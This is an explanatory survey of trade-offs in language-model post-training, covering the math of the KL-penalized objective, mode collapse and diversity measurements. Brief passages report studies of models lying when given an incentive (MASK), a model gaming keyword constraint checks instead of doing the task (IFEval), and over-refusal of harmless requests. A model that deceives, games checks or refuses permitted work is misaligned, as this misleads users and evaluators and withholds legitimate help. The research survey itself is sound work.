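# Trade-offs among factuality, instruction following, output diversity and safety in language model training

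## The four aims, how they are trained and how they are measured

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one small piece at a time, using probabilities learned from an enormous body of writing. Developers first train the network to predict text, which produces a base model. They then train it further to behave like a useful assistant, and this second phase is called post-training.

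Research on trade-offs in post-training often considers four aims. Factuality is how well a model's statements agree with the facts. Instruction following means doing what the prompt asks, including meeting its stated constraints on form and content. Output diversity is how much a model's answers differ when it is given the same prompt repeatedly. Safety, in the narrow sense common in this research, means declining to give help that could cause harm. These aims overlap with the older slogan "helpful, honest and harmless", which does not include diversity. Progress on one aim need not bring progress on another. In experiments in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), optimizing a small model for safety did not optimize it for factuality, or vice versa. Often, training for one aim weakens another.

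### Terms that are easy to confuse

An answer is faithful if it agrees with the text the model was given, whether or not that text is true. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), a paper on detecting model errors, the supplied text gives 2001 as Google's founding year and the model answers 1998, which is factual but unfaithful. Someone who wants a summary of a contract needs it to be faithful, even where the contract contains mistakes.

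A hallucination, in the usual sense, is a fluent, plausible statement that is false or unsupported. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) argues for a narrower definition that counts only output that conflicts with the model's training data or its input. For example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 might, in late 2024, name Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. The answer is wrong because Paris had hosted the Games by then, but it is not a hallucination under the narrower definition because it agrees with the training data. The distinction matters for repairs because fresh documents fix an outdated fact but do less for a model that fabricates information. However, the broader sense is easier to apply across experiments, since outsiders can rarely inspect training data.

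Two further properties, calibration and honesty, concern a model's relation to its own knowledge. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. A model that knows little can still be well calibrated. A model is honest when what it states agrees with what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a belief as the answer a model gives consistently when nothing pressures it to deceive. The benchmark puts a factual question neutrally, then sets a task that creates an incentive to state something false, and counts a lie when the two answers conflict. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60).

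Abstention and refusal can look identical in a model's output. A model abstains when it declines to answer because it does not know, and refuses when it declines because answering could cause harm. Abstention is the right response to a *HalluLens* question about a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist. Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a running process. The literature uses these terms loosely, and *HalluLens* calls its test of abstention "NonExistentRefusal".

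Finally, answers can be diverse in wording or in meaning, and one can rise while the other falls. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released a copy from every training stage. They drew 16 answers per prompt. On a story-writing task, a score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished reasoning model, while a score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Researchers use the term mode collapse when a model's outputs concentrate on a few of many good answers.

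### The training pipeline

Training starts with text prediction. At each position in the training text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and training adjusts the network to raise the log-probability of the token that actually came next. This objective doesn't refer to truth or to a user's wishes, a gap that Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, call "objective mismatch". Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, illustrate it with a misconception that half of all people hold. Developers want a model to know about the misconception without asserting it in half of its answers. The mismatch also affects the form of the output. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a large base model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was".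 The model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Developers train the model to reproduce good answers to a set of prompts, which teaches it the format of a conversation and the basics of following instructions. The answers may come from people or from other models. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 was fine-tuned on about 2.3 million worked solutions from just two other models.

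Imitation needs someone to write a good answer, and judging between two answers is often easier. So in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model produces pairs of answers to the same prompt and people mark the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a single number r. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, ties those numbers to the judgments:

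P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the prompt and y₁ and y₂ are the two answers. The formula predicts an even split among judges when the rewards are equal, and predicts that 73% of judgments go to the higher-scoring answer when it leads by one point. Chaudhari and colleagues note that annotators see a minute share of all possible prompts and answers, so the scores become unreliable on unfamiliar text. They also note that a single score averages over people who disagree, so it cannot record that different readers want different answers.

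In the last step of RLHF, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers earn more reward, with a penalty for straying from where it began:

maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here π is the model in training, or more exactly the probabilities it gives to possible answers. E is the average over prompts x from the training set and answers y sampled from π. The reference model π₀ is normally a frozen copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning. KL(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) over the same prompts and answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as π gives more probability to answers that are rare under π₀. The number β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized, so a larger β keeps the model closer to π₀ and leaves it less room to increase reward. For example, if an answer has a probability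 of 1% under the reference model and 50% under the new one, its log-ratio is about 3.9. With β = 0.1, the answer then needs roughly 0.4 points of extra reward to offset its own term in the average.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the model near text on which the reward model is accurate, and it is meant to preserve diversity by preventing collapse onto single high-reward answers. How well it preserves diversity is open to doubt, and the objective's exact solution helps to explain why. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, aims at the same objective without a separate reward model or sampling during training. It uses a fixed set of judged pairs and raises the probability of the preferred answer against that of the rejected one, with each probability taken relative to π₀. RLHF and DPO are the two main forms of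 preference training.

Current pipelines usually add a stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Lambert describes as the newest type of post-training. A program replaces the reward model and checks, for example, whether a mathematical answer is correct. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report on that model family, describes the whole sequence of fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues note that the final stage has no KL penalty. The penalty is therefore a design choice, like the data and the reward.

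### How researchers score each aim

The common way to measure factuality is to ask short questions with known answers and count the correct responses. This rewards guessing, because an abstention scores the same as an error. One remedy is to score only the questions a model attempts, but that rewards a model for attempting few. The choice of score can change which model ranks higher. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 answered 57.0% of all questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 55.7%. But GPT-5 declined to commit to an answer on 13.3% of questions, against 1.9% for o3, and of the questions each model attempted, GPT-5 got 64.3% right and o3 58.2%. Such tests also measure memory more than reliability in use, since models with search tools score almost perfectly on the question set of *SimpleQA Verified* (2025).

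Faithfulness scores usually come from another language model, the judge, which checks answers for claims that the supplied document does not support. An evasive answer can easily pass this check without being useful. For example, a model asked why a company's revenue fell may reply that the company "faced challenges". Cheng and colleagues use a second check to disqualify such answers. The judges also make mistakes. On 320 human-rated answers, the two chosen judges had F1 scores of 80 to 85 out of 100 for recognizing supported answers but only 46 to 50 for recognizing unsupported ones. F1 counts both misses and false alarms.

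To score instruction following, researchers often give the model constraints that a short program can verify, such as a maximum number of sentences. IFEval, the standard test, has 541 prompts built from 25 constraint templates. The program checks only the constraint, so a response can pass without doing the task. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on such checks that was given a pricing problem about a flower shop and told to include certain keywords. It printed the keywords over and over. The paper also reports that models scoring above 80% on IFEval can score below 50% on IFBench, the paper's own set of 58 unfamiliar constraints. Under the classification in *LIFT* (2026), both tests cover style but not content.

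Diversity scores are calculated from a batch of answers to one prompt. Scores of wording count distinct word sequences or measure the overlap between answers, so gibberish does well on them. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) reports that samples drawn at high temperature (a setting that makes the choice of tokens more random) often contain strings that belong to no natural language. Scores of meaning typically convert each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measure how close the embeddings are. These scores can overstate how similar answers are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, took pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, and found that 20% to 32% of them still exceeded a similarity threshold that earlier work had treated as a sign of convergence. A third approach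 counts ideas directly. The NoveltyBench test, as *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it, uses a classifier trained on 1,100 human-labelled pairs to group equivalent answers, and the score is the number of groups, so its accuracy depends on how well the classifier identifies equivalent answers.

A safety evaluation needs to measure wrongful refusals as well as harmful answers, because a model that refuses everything never gives a harmful answer. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a model answers harmful requests with hazardous information (false acceptance) and how often it refuses harmless ones (false rejection). The paper's overall safety score combines both rates with a broader harmlessness rating, but a single score can hide which mistake a model is making.

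### Real trade-offs and poor recipes

Suppose a developer has four models and scores them on two aims. The figures are invented.

| Model | Correct answers to factual questions | Distinct ideas in 10 samples of a creative prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 2 |
| B | 80% | 5 |
| C | 65% | 8 |
| D | 70% | 4 |

Models A, B and C form the Pareto frontier, which means that no model in the table beats any of them on one aim without losing to it on the other. Moving from C to B is a true trade-off, because it gains 15 points of factuality but loses three ideas. Model D sits inside the frontier, because B is better on both aims. If a developer started with C, trained it for factuality and ended up with D, the model would gain five points and lose half its ideas. A better recipe could have avoided some of that loss, since B gains three times as much factuality and loses fewer ideas. Before-and-after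 comparisons of a single model, which are common in this literature, cannot show how much of a loss was avoidable.

Pyatkin and colleagues found a trade-off between instruction following and answer quality when training Tülu, an 8-billion-parameter model. It started at 81.1 on IFEval and 33.5 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality. Training on constraint checks alone changed these scores to 92.2 and 21.3. When they mixed in a reward for answering the actual question, the scores were 86.1 and 31.6. The mixed reward thus gained five points on IFEval and lost about two on AlpacaEval 2, while constraint checks alone gained another six and lost another ten. But on the unfamiliar constraints of IFBench, the mixed reward gave up most of the gain, raising the score from 25.5 to 30, compared with 44.6 for constraint checks alone.

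A frontier of this kind covers only existing models, so it can show that a training recipe is poor but not that a loss is unavoidable. A new method may move the frontier outward. For example, *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that standard fine-tuning raised quality but reduced diversity. Changing the training objective made output more diverse and left factual performance largely unchanged, so at least part of the lost diversity was due to the standard objective.

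Showing that a loss is unavoidable takes a stronger argument, one that covers every possible training recipe. Sometimes the argument follows from the definitions of the aims. If a question has exactly one right answer, correct answers can't differ in meaning, so improving accuracy must eventually narrow the range of meanings. Most prompts allow more than one acceptable answer. For each loss that experiments report, the question is whether every model that improved as much on one aim would have to suffer it, or whether it comes from the developers' choice of data, objective or scoring.

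## Why preference training narrows a model's outputs

Preference training reduces output diversity partly because its objective favors narrow output. For any given prompt, the KL-penalized objective has exactly one optimal distribution over answers, in which a small difference in reward between two answers can become a very large difference in how often the model gives them. A model can therefore lose variety even when the reward model is accurate and the training works perfectly. Diversity also falls because raters prefer familiar text and because an update made for one prompt changes the answers to others.

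### The exact solution of the objective

Take a single prompt and write r(y) for the reward of answer y. The objective is then

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ]

where the sum runs over all possible answers. To find the best π, multiply the reference probability of each answer by exp(r(y)/β), then divide by the total, Z, so that the results add up to one:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

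Rewriting the objective in terms of π\* gives

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π\* )

The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π\* and negative otherwise, so π\* is the optimum. DPO optimizes the same objective by a different method, so it has the same optimum.

Z cancels when we compare two answers:

π\*(y₁) / π\*(y₂) = [ π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂) ] · exp( ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β )

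The odds between two answers start at their reference value and grow exponentially with the difference in reward. With β = 0.1, a lead of 0.1 points multiplies an answer's odds by 2.7, and a lead of one point multiplies them by about 22,000. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025) that with β = 0.001, a common setting, a lead of 0.1 points makes one answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

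*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) correctly proves that π\* gives some probability to every answer the reference model could produce, and concludes that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. But the proof sets no useful minimum for that probability. An answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will almost certainly never appear in the samples a user draws.

### How a slight majority becomes a near-certain answer

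Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, apply this solution to raters who disagree. Suppose a share p of raters prefers answer A to answer B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, p = σ(r(A) − r(B)), so an accurate reward model will score A above B by log(p/(1−p)). If the reference model gives both answers the same probability, the odds of A after training are

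π\*(A) / π\*(B) = ( p / (1−p) )^(1/β)

The table shows how often the optimal model gives answer A. With p = 0.6, raters favor A by odds of 1.5 to 1. When β = 1, the model has the same odds and gives A 60% of the time. When β = 0.1, the odds rise to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives A about 98% of the time. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1.

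| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Training can turn a slight majority preference among raters into a near-certain output, even when the reward model has learned the raters' split correctly and the optimizer has found the best solution. This also happens with small matters of style. If raters slightly prefer one of two synonyms, the trained model will use that word nearly every time.

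The reference model can reduce this narrowing but rarely prevents it. If the reference model gave A only 10% of the time, the optimal model with p = 0.6 and β = 0.1 would still give A about 87% of the time.

Whether the sharpening does harm depends on why raters disagree. If the 40% who chose B misread the question, concentrating on A removes their mistakes, much as a majority vote would. If they like B better, the model stops giving them the answer they prefer. Comparison data show the split but not the reason for it. Slocum and colleagues trained on a dataset in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, and note that researchers attribute much of that disagreement to random error. They suggest that this noise could explain why their models did best with less sharpening than usual but more than β = 1 gives.

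### The dispute over the KL penalty

Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the loss of diversity. Their case rests on splitting the penalty into two parts:

−KL( π ‖ π₀ ) = H(π) + Σ π(y) · log π₀(y)

H(π) is the entropy of the model's output, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. The second part rewards answers that are likely under the reference model. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) also describes the penalty as a bonus for fluent text plus a bonus for variety. Because β multiplies both parts, lowering it to let the model move away from the reference also lowers the bonus for variety. Slocum and colleagues give the two parts separate weights, so a developer can reward one without the other.

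*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to the reward term instead. Maximizing average reward always favors the highest-scoring answer, and the KL penalty "merely opposes this pressure". The formula for π\* supports this description, since the model returns to the reference as β grows and concentrates on the answer with the most reward as β shrinks. But it is also compatible with the objection by Slocum and colleagues that the KL penalty, the only term limiting collapse, also keeps the model close to the reference model's behavior.

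Another argument concerns the direction of the penalty, because KL divergence is not symmetric. The usual penalty, reverse KL or KL(π ‖ π₀), averages over answers from the model in training. Forward KL, KL(π₀ ‖ π), averages over answers from the reference model. Reverse KL penalizes the model only a little for dropping an answer altogether, because an answer that the model never gives adds nothing to the average. Under forward KL, the penalty grows without limit as the trained model's probability of giving that answer approaches zero. This is why textbooks and Lambert call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mode-covering". Lambert adds that mode-seeking lets a model learn a new behavior without disturbing old ones, so it forgets less.

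GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, scores each answer against others sampled for the same prompt. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the narrowing of models' outputs under GRPO to reverse KL and proposes an approximation to forward KL.

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the textbook intuition does not carry over. It comes from fitting a simple shape, such as a single bell curve, to a target with several peaks. The curve cannot cover all the peaks, so the direction of the divergence decides whether it settles on one or stretches across them. A language model is flexible enough to match a target with many peaks, and a perfect optimizer would match it in either direction. The important question is then whether the target itself is diverse. They show that swapping the penalty for forward KL changes the target to

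π\*(y) = β · π₀(y) / ( Λ − r(y) )

where Λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one.

We can calculate how much the direction matters for two answers that are equally likely under the reference model and differ in reward by 0.1.

| β | Share of the better answer, reverse KL | Share of the better answer, forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73% | 71% |
| 0.001 | effectively 100% | 99.5% |

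The strength of the penalty matters far more than its direction. At small β, a model trained with forward KL still gives the weaker answer in about one sample in 200, but few users would notice so little variety.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* and GX-Chen and colleagues partly discuss different divergences. In the derivation above, the penalty KL(π ‖ π₀) measures distance from the reference model, and KL(π ‖ π\*) measures distance from the optimum. *Beyond Mode Collapse* proposes reversing the second. This would not help a perfect optimizer, but real training uses a limited number of samples, and once a model stops giving an answer, it gets no further signal that the answer was good. The direction of the second divergence could therefore matter in practice even if it doesn't change the optimum.

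Experiments suggest that reversing the KL penalty is not enough to preserve diversity. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several penalties on an artificial task with many correct answers, using exact calculations instead of samples. Forward KL, reverse KL and a plain entropy bonus all either gave up some correctness or moved further from the reference model's mix of correct answers than a penalty that applied only to correct answers. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) shows that a common way of estimating the penalty regularizes in the opposite direction to the one intended. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) confirms that the standard GRPO estimate accidentally minimizes forward KL, and the GRPO models in that paper still lost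 diversity. This is imperfect evidence against forward KL, since the accidental version behaves poorly when the model is far from its reference.

### Raters' taste for familiar text

So far the raters' preferences have been taken as given, but those preferences may themselves favor narrow output. A 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues, *Verbalized Sampling*, argues that people who compare answers tend to choose the more conventional one, a tendency it calls typicality bias. Psychologists have long found that people like what they have seen before and judge text that is easy to read as more truthful. The paper models the effect by adding a term to the reward:

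r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π₀(y)

Here r_true is how useful the answer really is, and α measures how much raters favor text that a base model finds likely.

To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether people rated the answer that was more likely under a base model as more helpful. People tended to do so, and α was estimated at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when its likelihood relative to the other answer moved from one standard deviation below average to one above.

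However, matching answers on correctness does not control for other qualities. Likely text may also be clearer or better organized, which would give raters good reason to prefer it. A second test in the paper has the same weakness. Across four datasets, five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 52% to 62% of pairs, but a base model might assign higher probability to better answers for reasons unrelated to familiarity. In one of those datasets, GPT-4 rather than people judged the answers.

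If the bias is real, its effect follows from the optimum. Substituting the biased reward into π\* gives

π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ · exp( r_true(y) / β ), with γ = 1 + α/β

Without the bias, two equally useful answers would keep the odds they had under the reference model. The bias raises γ above 1, which shifts the odds toward the more typical answer. The effect could be large for one-word answers. If α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7, and an answer that led by 60% to 40% before training would lead by 94% to 6% afterwards.

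The published estimates imply much less sharpening for longer answers. The researchers measured likelihood as an average per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is 100 times as large for a 100-token answer. The matching α is therefore 100 times smaller, and γ falls to about 1.06 at β = 0.1. Typicality bias of the measured size would then barely sharpen a choice between two paragraphs, although γ would still be about 1.6 at β = 0.01. The evidence for a bias in the data is therefore stronger than the evidence for the paper's claim that this bias plays a central role in mode collapse.

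The paper's remedy needs no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their corresponding probabilities, instead of asking for one joke. In the paper's example, five separate requests produced the same joke each time, about a coffee that "got mugged", while a single request for five jokes produced five different ones. This works because a model that has collapsed onto its most likely response will still vary its jokes if that response is a varied list. On creative writing tasks, the paper reports 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as direct prompting, without loss of factual accuracy or safety.

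Much of this gain comes from asking for several answers at once, with or without probabilities. Human raters scored how different the two jokes in a pair were, on a scale from 1 to 4. Direct requests averaged 1.83, requests for a plain list 2.93, and verbalized sampling, which adds probabilities to the list, 3.01. The probabilities helped more with poems, where the averages were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* that asking a model for all its answers in a single prompt produced a more varied set than asking for one or two at a time. In the *Verbalized Sampling* experiments, larger models gained more diversity from the method than smaller ones, which sometimes wrote worse when asked for a list. Lists also take more computation to generate than single answers.

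Rewording a prompt cannot restore ideas that preference training has erased from a model. Since some prompts do make the outputs more varied, at least some of the lost variety must still be in the model, which doesn't produce it when asked for one answer.

### Narrowing under rewards for correct answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the raters with a program that gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one, so all correct answers get the same reward. According to the formula for π\*, their relative odds should stay the same as in the reference model. If the reference model solves a problem by algebra nine times as often as by geometry, the optimal model will too, whatever the value of β. Training should remove wrong answers without narrowing the choice among correct ones, although it will never make the rarer method as common as the other.

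In practice the narrowing can go further. GX-Chen and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter model to pick 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded either number equally. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended with the model producing only one number. In most of them it was 1, which the untrained model already favored. The optimum preserves the original odds between the two numbers, so something in the course of training must have added to the imbalance. A likely cause is chance. If one number happens to come up more often early on, it collects more reward and becomes more likely still. The researchers prevented the collapse in many runs by raising the reward for the rarer number, so developers have some control over this form of narrowing too.

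The narrowing also spreads from one problem to another. Song and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics questions and recorded every answer sampled during training. They then drew the same number of answers from the untrained models. The models in training solved new questions faster at first but later fell behind, and by the end they had solved fewer of the training questions than the untrained models had. They had also tried fewer distinct answers, even on questions they had never solved.

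That last finding is surprising because unsolved questions give the model nothing to learn from. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for that question, so when every answer scores 0, the differences are all zero. If training on some questions did not affect the others, the model would answer unsolved questions as it did before training. Song and colleagues conclude that as the model concentrates its answers on solved questions, its answers to all questions become less varied. This especially slows learning on hard questions, because the model can be rewarded for a correct answer only after it happens to produce one.

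Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, describes a mechanism that could cause such spreading. Before choosing each token, a language model converts the text so far into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, which its final layer uses to score every possible next token. When training rewards a token in one context, part of the update carries over to other contexts in proportion to how closely their feature vectors align. Tomihari found that the vectors for unrelated texts align quite closely, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in another, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. Rewarding an answer that begins "Sure" would therefore tend to make "Sure" a more likely opening for other prompts too, though not always, because the rest of the update can differ between contexts.

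Tomihari tested this by measuring the entropy of each answer's first token. That token depends only on the prompt, so it allows a fair comparison of models whose answers later diverge. Entropy fell steadily during GRPO training. After one pass through the data, it averaged 1.52 on high-reward examples and 2.44 on low-reward ones, like choosing among about 5 and 11 equally likely tokens if the figures use natural logarithms. Tomihari takes this as a sign that high-reward answers drive the narrowing. But entropy varied widely within each group, and the groups may have differed before training. The experiment also used a 2.8-billion-parameter model and a reward model that scores general quality, so its link to the mathematics results of Song and colleagues is an inference.

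Another of Tomihari's measurements helps explain why narrowing is hard to separate from improvement. Tomihari drew N answers per prompt from the model before and after reinforcement learning, and each time kept the one with the highest reward. The trained model's advantage shrank as N grew. Training had partly made the model give, on the first try, good answers that it could already produce in several tries.

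## How much diversity is lost and how much can be recovered

The optimum of the KL-penalized objective explains why preference training narrows a model's outputs, but not how far real models have narrowed, because training may stop well short of that optimum. In most experiments, a tuned model's answers vary less than those of the model it started from. Estimates of the loss range from almost none of the diversity to most of it, depending on the training recipe and how researchers measure diversity.

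### Better summaries, less variety

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) made an early comparison using LLaMA, a base model with 7 billion parameters, trained to summarize Reddit posts. One version had only supervised fine-tuning, and another then had RLHF with β = 0.05. As a control, the researchers drew 16 summaries from the fine-tuned model and kept the one that the reward model scored highest.

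GPT-4 compared the summaries with reference summaries. The RLHF model did better than the fine-tuned model both on Reddit posts and on news articles, which were not in the fine-tuning data. Quality dropped by about the same amount for both models from Reddit to news, so on this task RLHF was better overall but no more robust. It was clearly more robust in a separate test of instruction following, where the hardest prompts contained several steps.

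To measure diversity, Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries were much more alike in wording and in their embeddings. The models were about equal on a third score, which counts how often sentences from the summaries contradict or imply one another. Summaries of the same post are unlikely to contradict each other, so there may have been little for that score to measure.

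The RLHF model's summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike. The best-of-16 control used the same reward model but showed no such drop in wording or embedding diversity, so the reward model's scoring can't be the whole cause. Something in the reinforcement learning must make the model's text more uniform across prompts.

When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the KL penalty by raising its coefficient, β, the summaries got worse, as expected, but they also became less varied. In theory, a stronger penalty should hold the model closer to its more varied starting point. The result suggests that training runs can end up far from the optimum, and that developers can't rely on β to restore variety.

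Most of the evidence also comes from short summaries. In early tests on instruction following, the researchers found no meaningful difference in diversity, which they attribute to using measures designed for shorter text. They suspect that some trade-off between performance and diversity is unavoidable, but that current methods could still improve one without reducing the other.

### Losses that vary with the recipe

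Liu (2026) compared more recent models in *The Alignment Tax*. Liu sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and grouped similar answers. The main score is the share of questions for which all ten answers fell into one group.

| Model | Training | Questions with only one group | Average groups per ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
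| Qwen3-14B | Full post-training | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Full post-training | 5.5% | 7.27 |
| Mistral-7B | Full post-training | 1.0% | 7.87 |
| Zephyr-7B | Base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| Zephyr-7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| Zephyr-7B | Fine-tuning, then DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Fine-tuning, DPO and verifiable rewards | 0.5% | 9.31 |

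Zephyr and Tülu 3 give the best evidence that the training recipe affects how much diversity is lost. They are similar in size, their base models were about equally varied, and both were trained using DPO with β = 0.1. Zephyr's preference training used a single dataset of about 60,000 pairs, while Tülu 3's drew on several domains, corrected for raters' preference for long answers, and was followed by training with verifiable rewards. Tülu 3 finished with nearly all the variety of its base model, and its last stages even recovered some of what fine-tuning had removed. Preference training at an ordinary β can therefore cause very little loss of diversity. However, the recipes differ in several ways at once, so the comparison can't show which difference helped. Qwen's much larger loss is harder to interpret because the model is also bigger and its developers released no intermediate versions.

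Liu concludes that DPO, not supervised fine-tuning, causes the collapse. The Zephyr figures support this only weakly, because the rise from 1.5% to 4.0% is from three questions to eight, and the average number of groups fell by about as much in supervised fine-tuning as in DPO.

The absolute rates also depend heavily on how the answers are grouped. Liu's main method compares pairs of adjacent characters in two answers, so it detects similar spelling, not similar meaning. On the full set of 790 questions, it put all ten answers in one group for 40% of questions, while a method based on embeddings did so for 79%. On the smaller set, where the spelling method gave 28.5%, a stricter test that required each answer to imply the other gave only 6% to 9%. Raising the limit on answer length from 40 tokens to 200 also lowered the rate, from 32% to 8% on a set of 50 questions.

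The paper's figures also show an unexplained rise in the rate of single groups, from 28% to 55%, as the similarity threshold goes up from 0.3 to 0.5. A stricter threshold should merge fewer answers, so the rate should fall. The comparison between a base model and its tuned version is safer than any single rate, because Liu scored both in the same way.

### Repeated answers hide uncertainty

Losing diversity also makes factual errors harder to detect. A common test of a model's uncertainty is to ask it the same question several times and check whether its answers differ. If post-training has made the model repeat one answer, the test will show no disagreement, even when that answer is wrong.

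Liu measured the damage with AUROC, the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty rating than a right one, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. On the 40% of TruthfulQA questions with a single group of answers, resampling necessarily scored 0.5. Raising the temperature reduced the problem but didn't solve it. In a test with five answers per question, the share of questions with one group was 62% at a temperature of 0.3 and still 38% at 1.5.

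An alternative is to measure the model's uncertainty about each next token as it writes a single answer. This scored 0.603 on the same questions. Zephyr kept about two-thirds of its base model's token-level uncertainty after DPO, which helps explain why the signal remains useful, though weak. Over all 790 questions, it scored 0.599 and the best resampling method scored 0.588, a difference that was not statistically significant.

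When a factual question has only one correct answer, a model should give that answer every time. Researchers therefore need prompts with many good answers to test whether models have lost good alternatives.

### Similarity within and between models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 such prompts from real conversations with chatbots. For 100 of these prompts, they sampled 50 answers from each of more than 70 models and compared the answers' embeddings. Among the 25 models they report in detail, a model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

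As a baseline for these figures, Jiang and colleagues give the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts, which is between 0.1 and 0.2, but they note that it is only a rough reference. A stricter baseline is the set of different-idea pairs that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, which have a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The lowest averages between models are therefore about the same as the similarity between two answers that share a topic and format but have different ideas. Some convergence remains, since pairs above 0.8 were two to three times as common in the original data as among the different-idea pairs.

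The best-known example in the original paper is the prompt "Write a metaphor about time". The answers seemed to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the metaphors in 2,150 of the original study's answers. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of them and weaving in only 3.3%, so the answers were even more concentrated than two clusters would suggest, though dozens of other comparisons also appeared occasionally. In a new sample from 15 more recent models, rivers appeared in 80.5%. The topic also made repetition easier to find, since models' answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

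Nobody has yet shown that human writers would be more varied. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and people might choose it nearly as often as language models do. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid human writers, but discarded it as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

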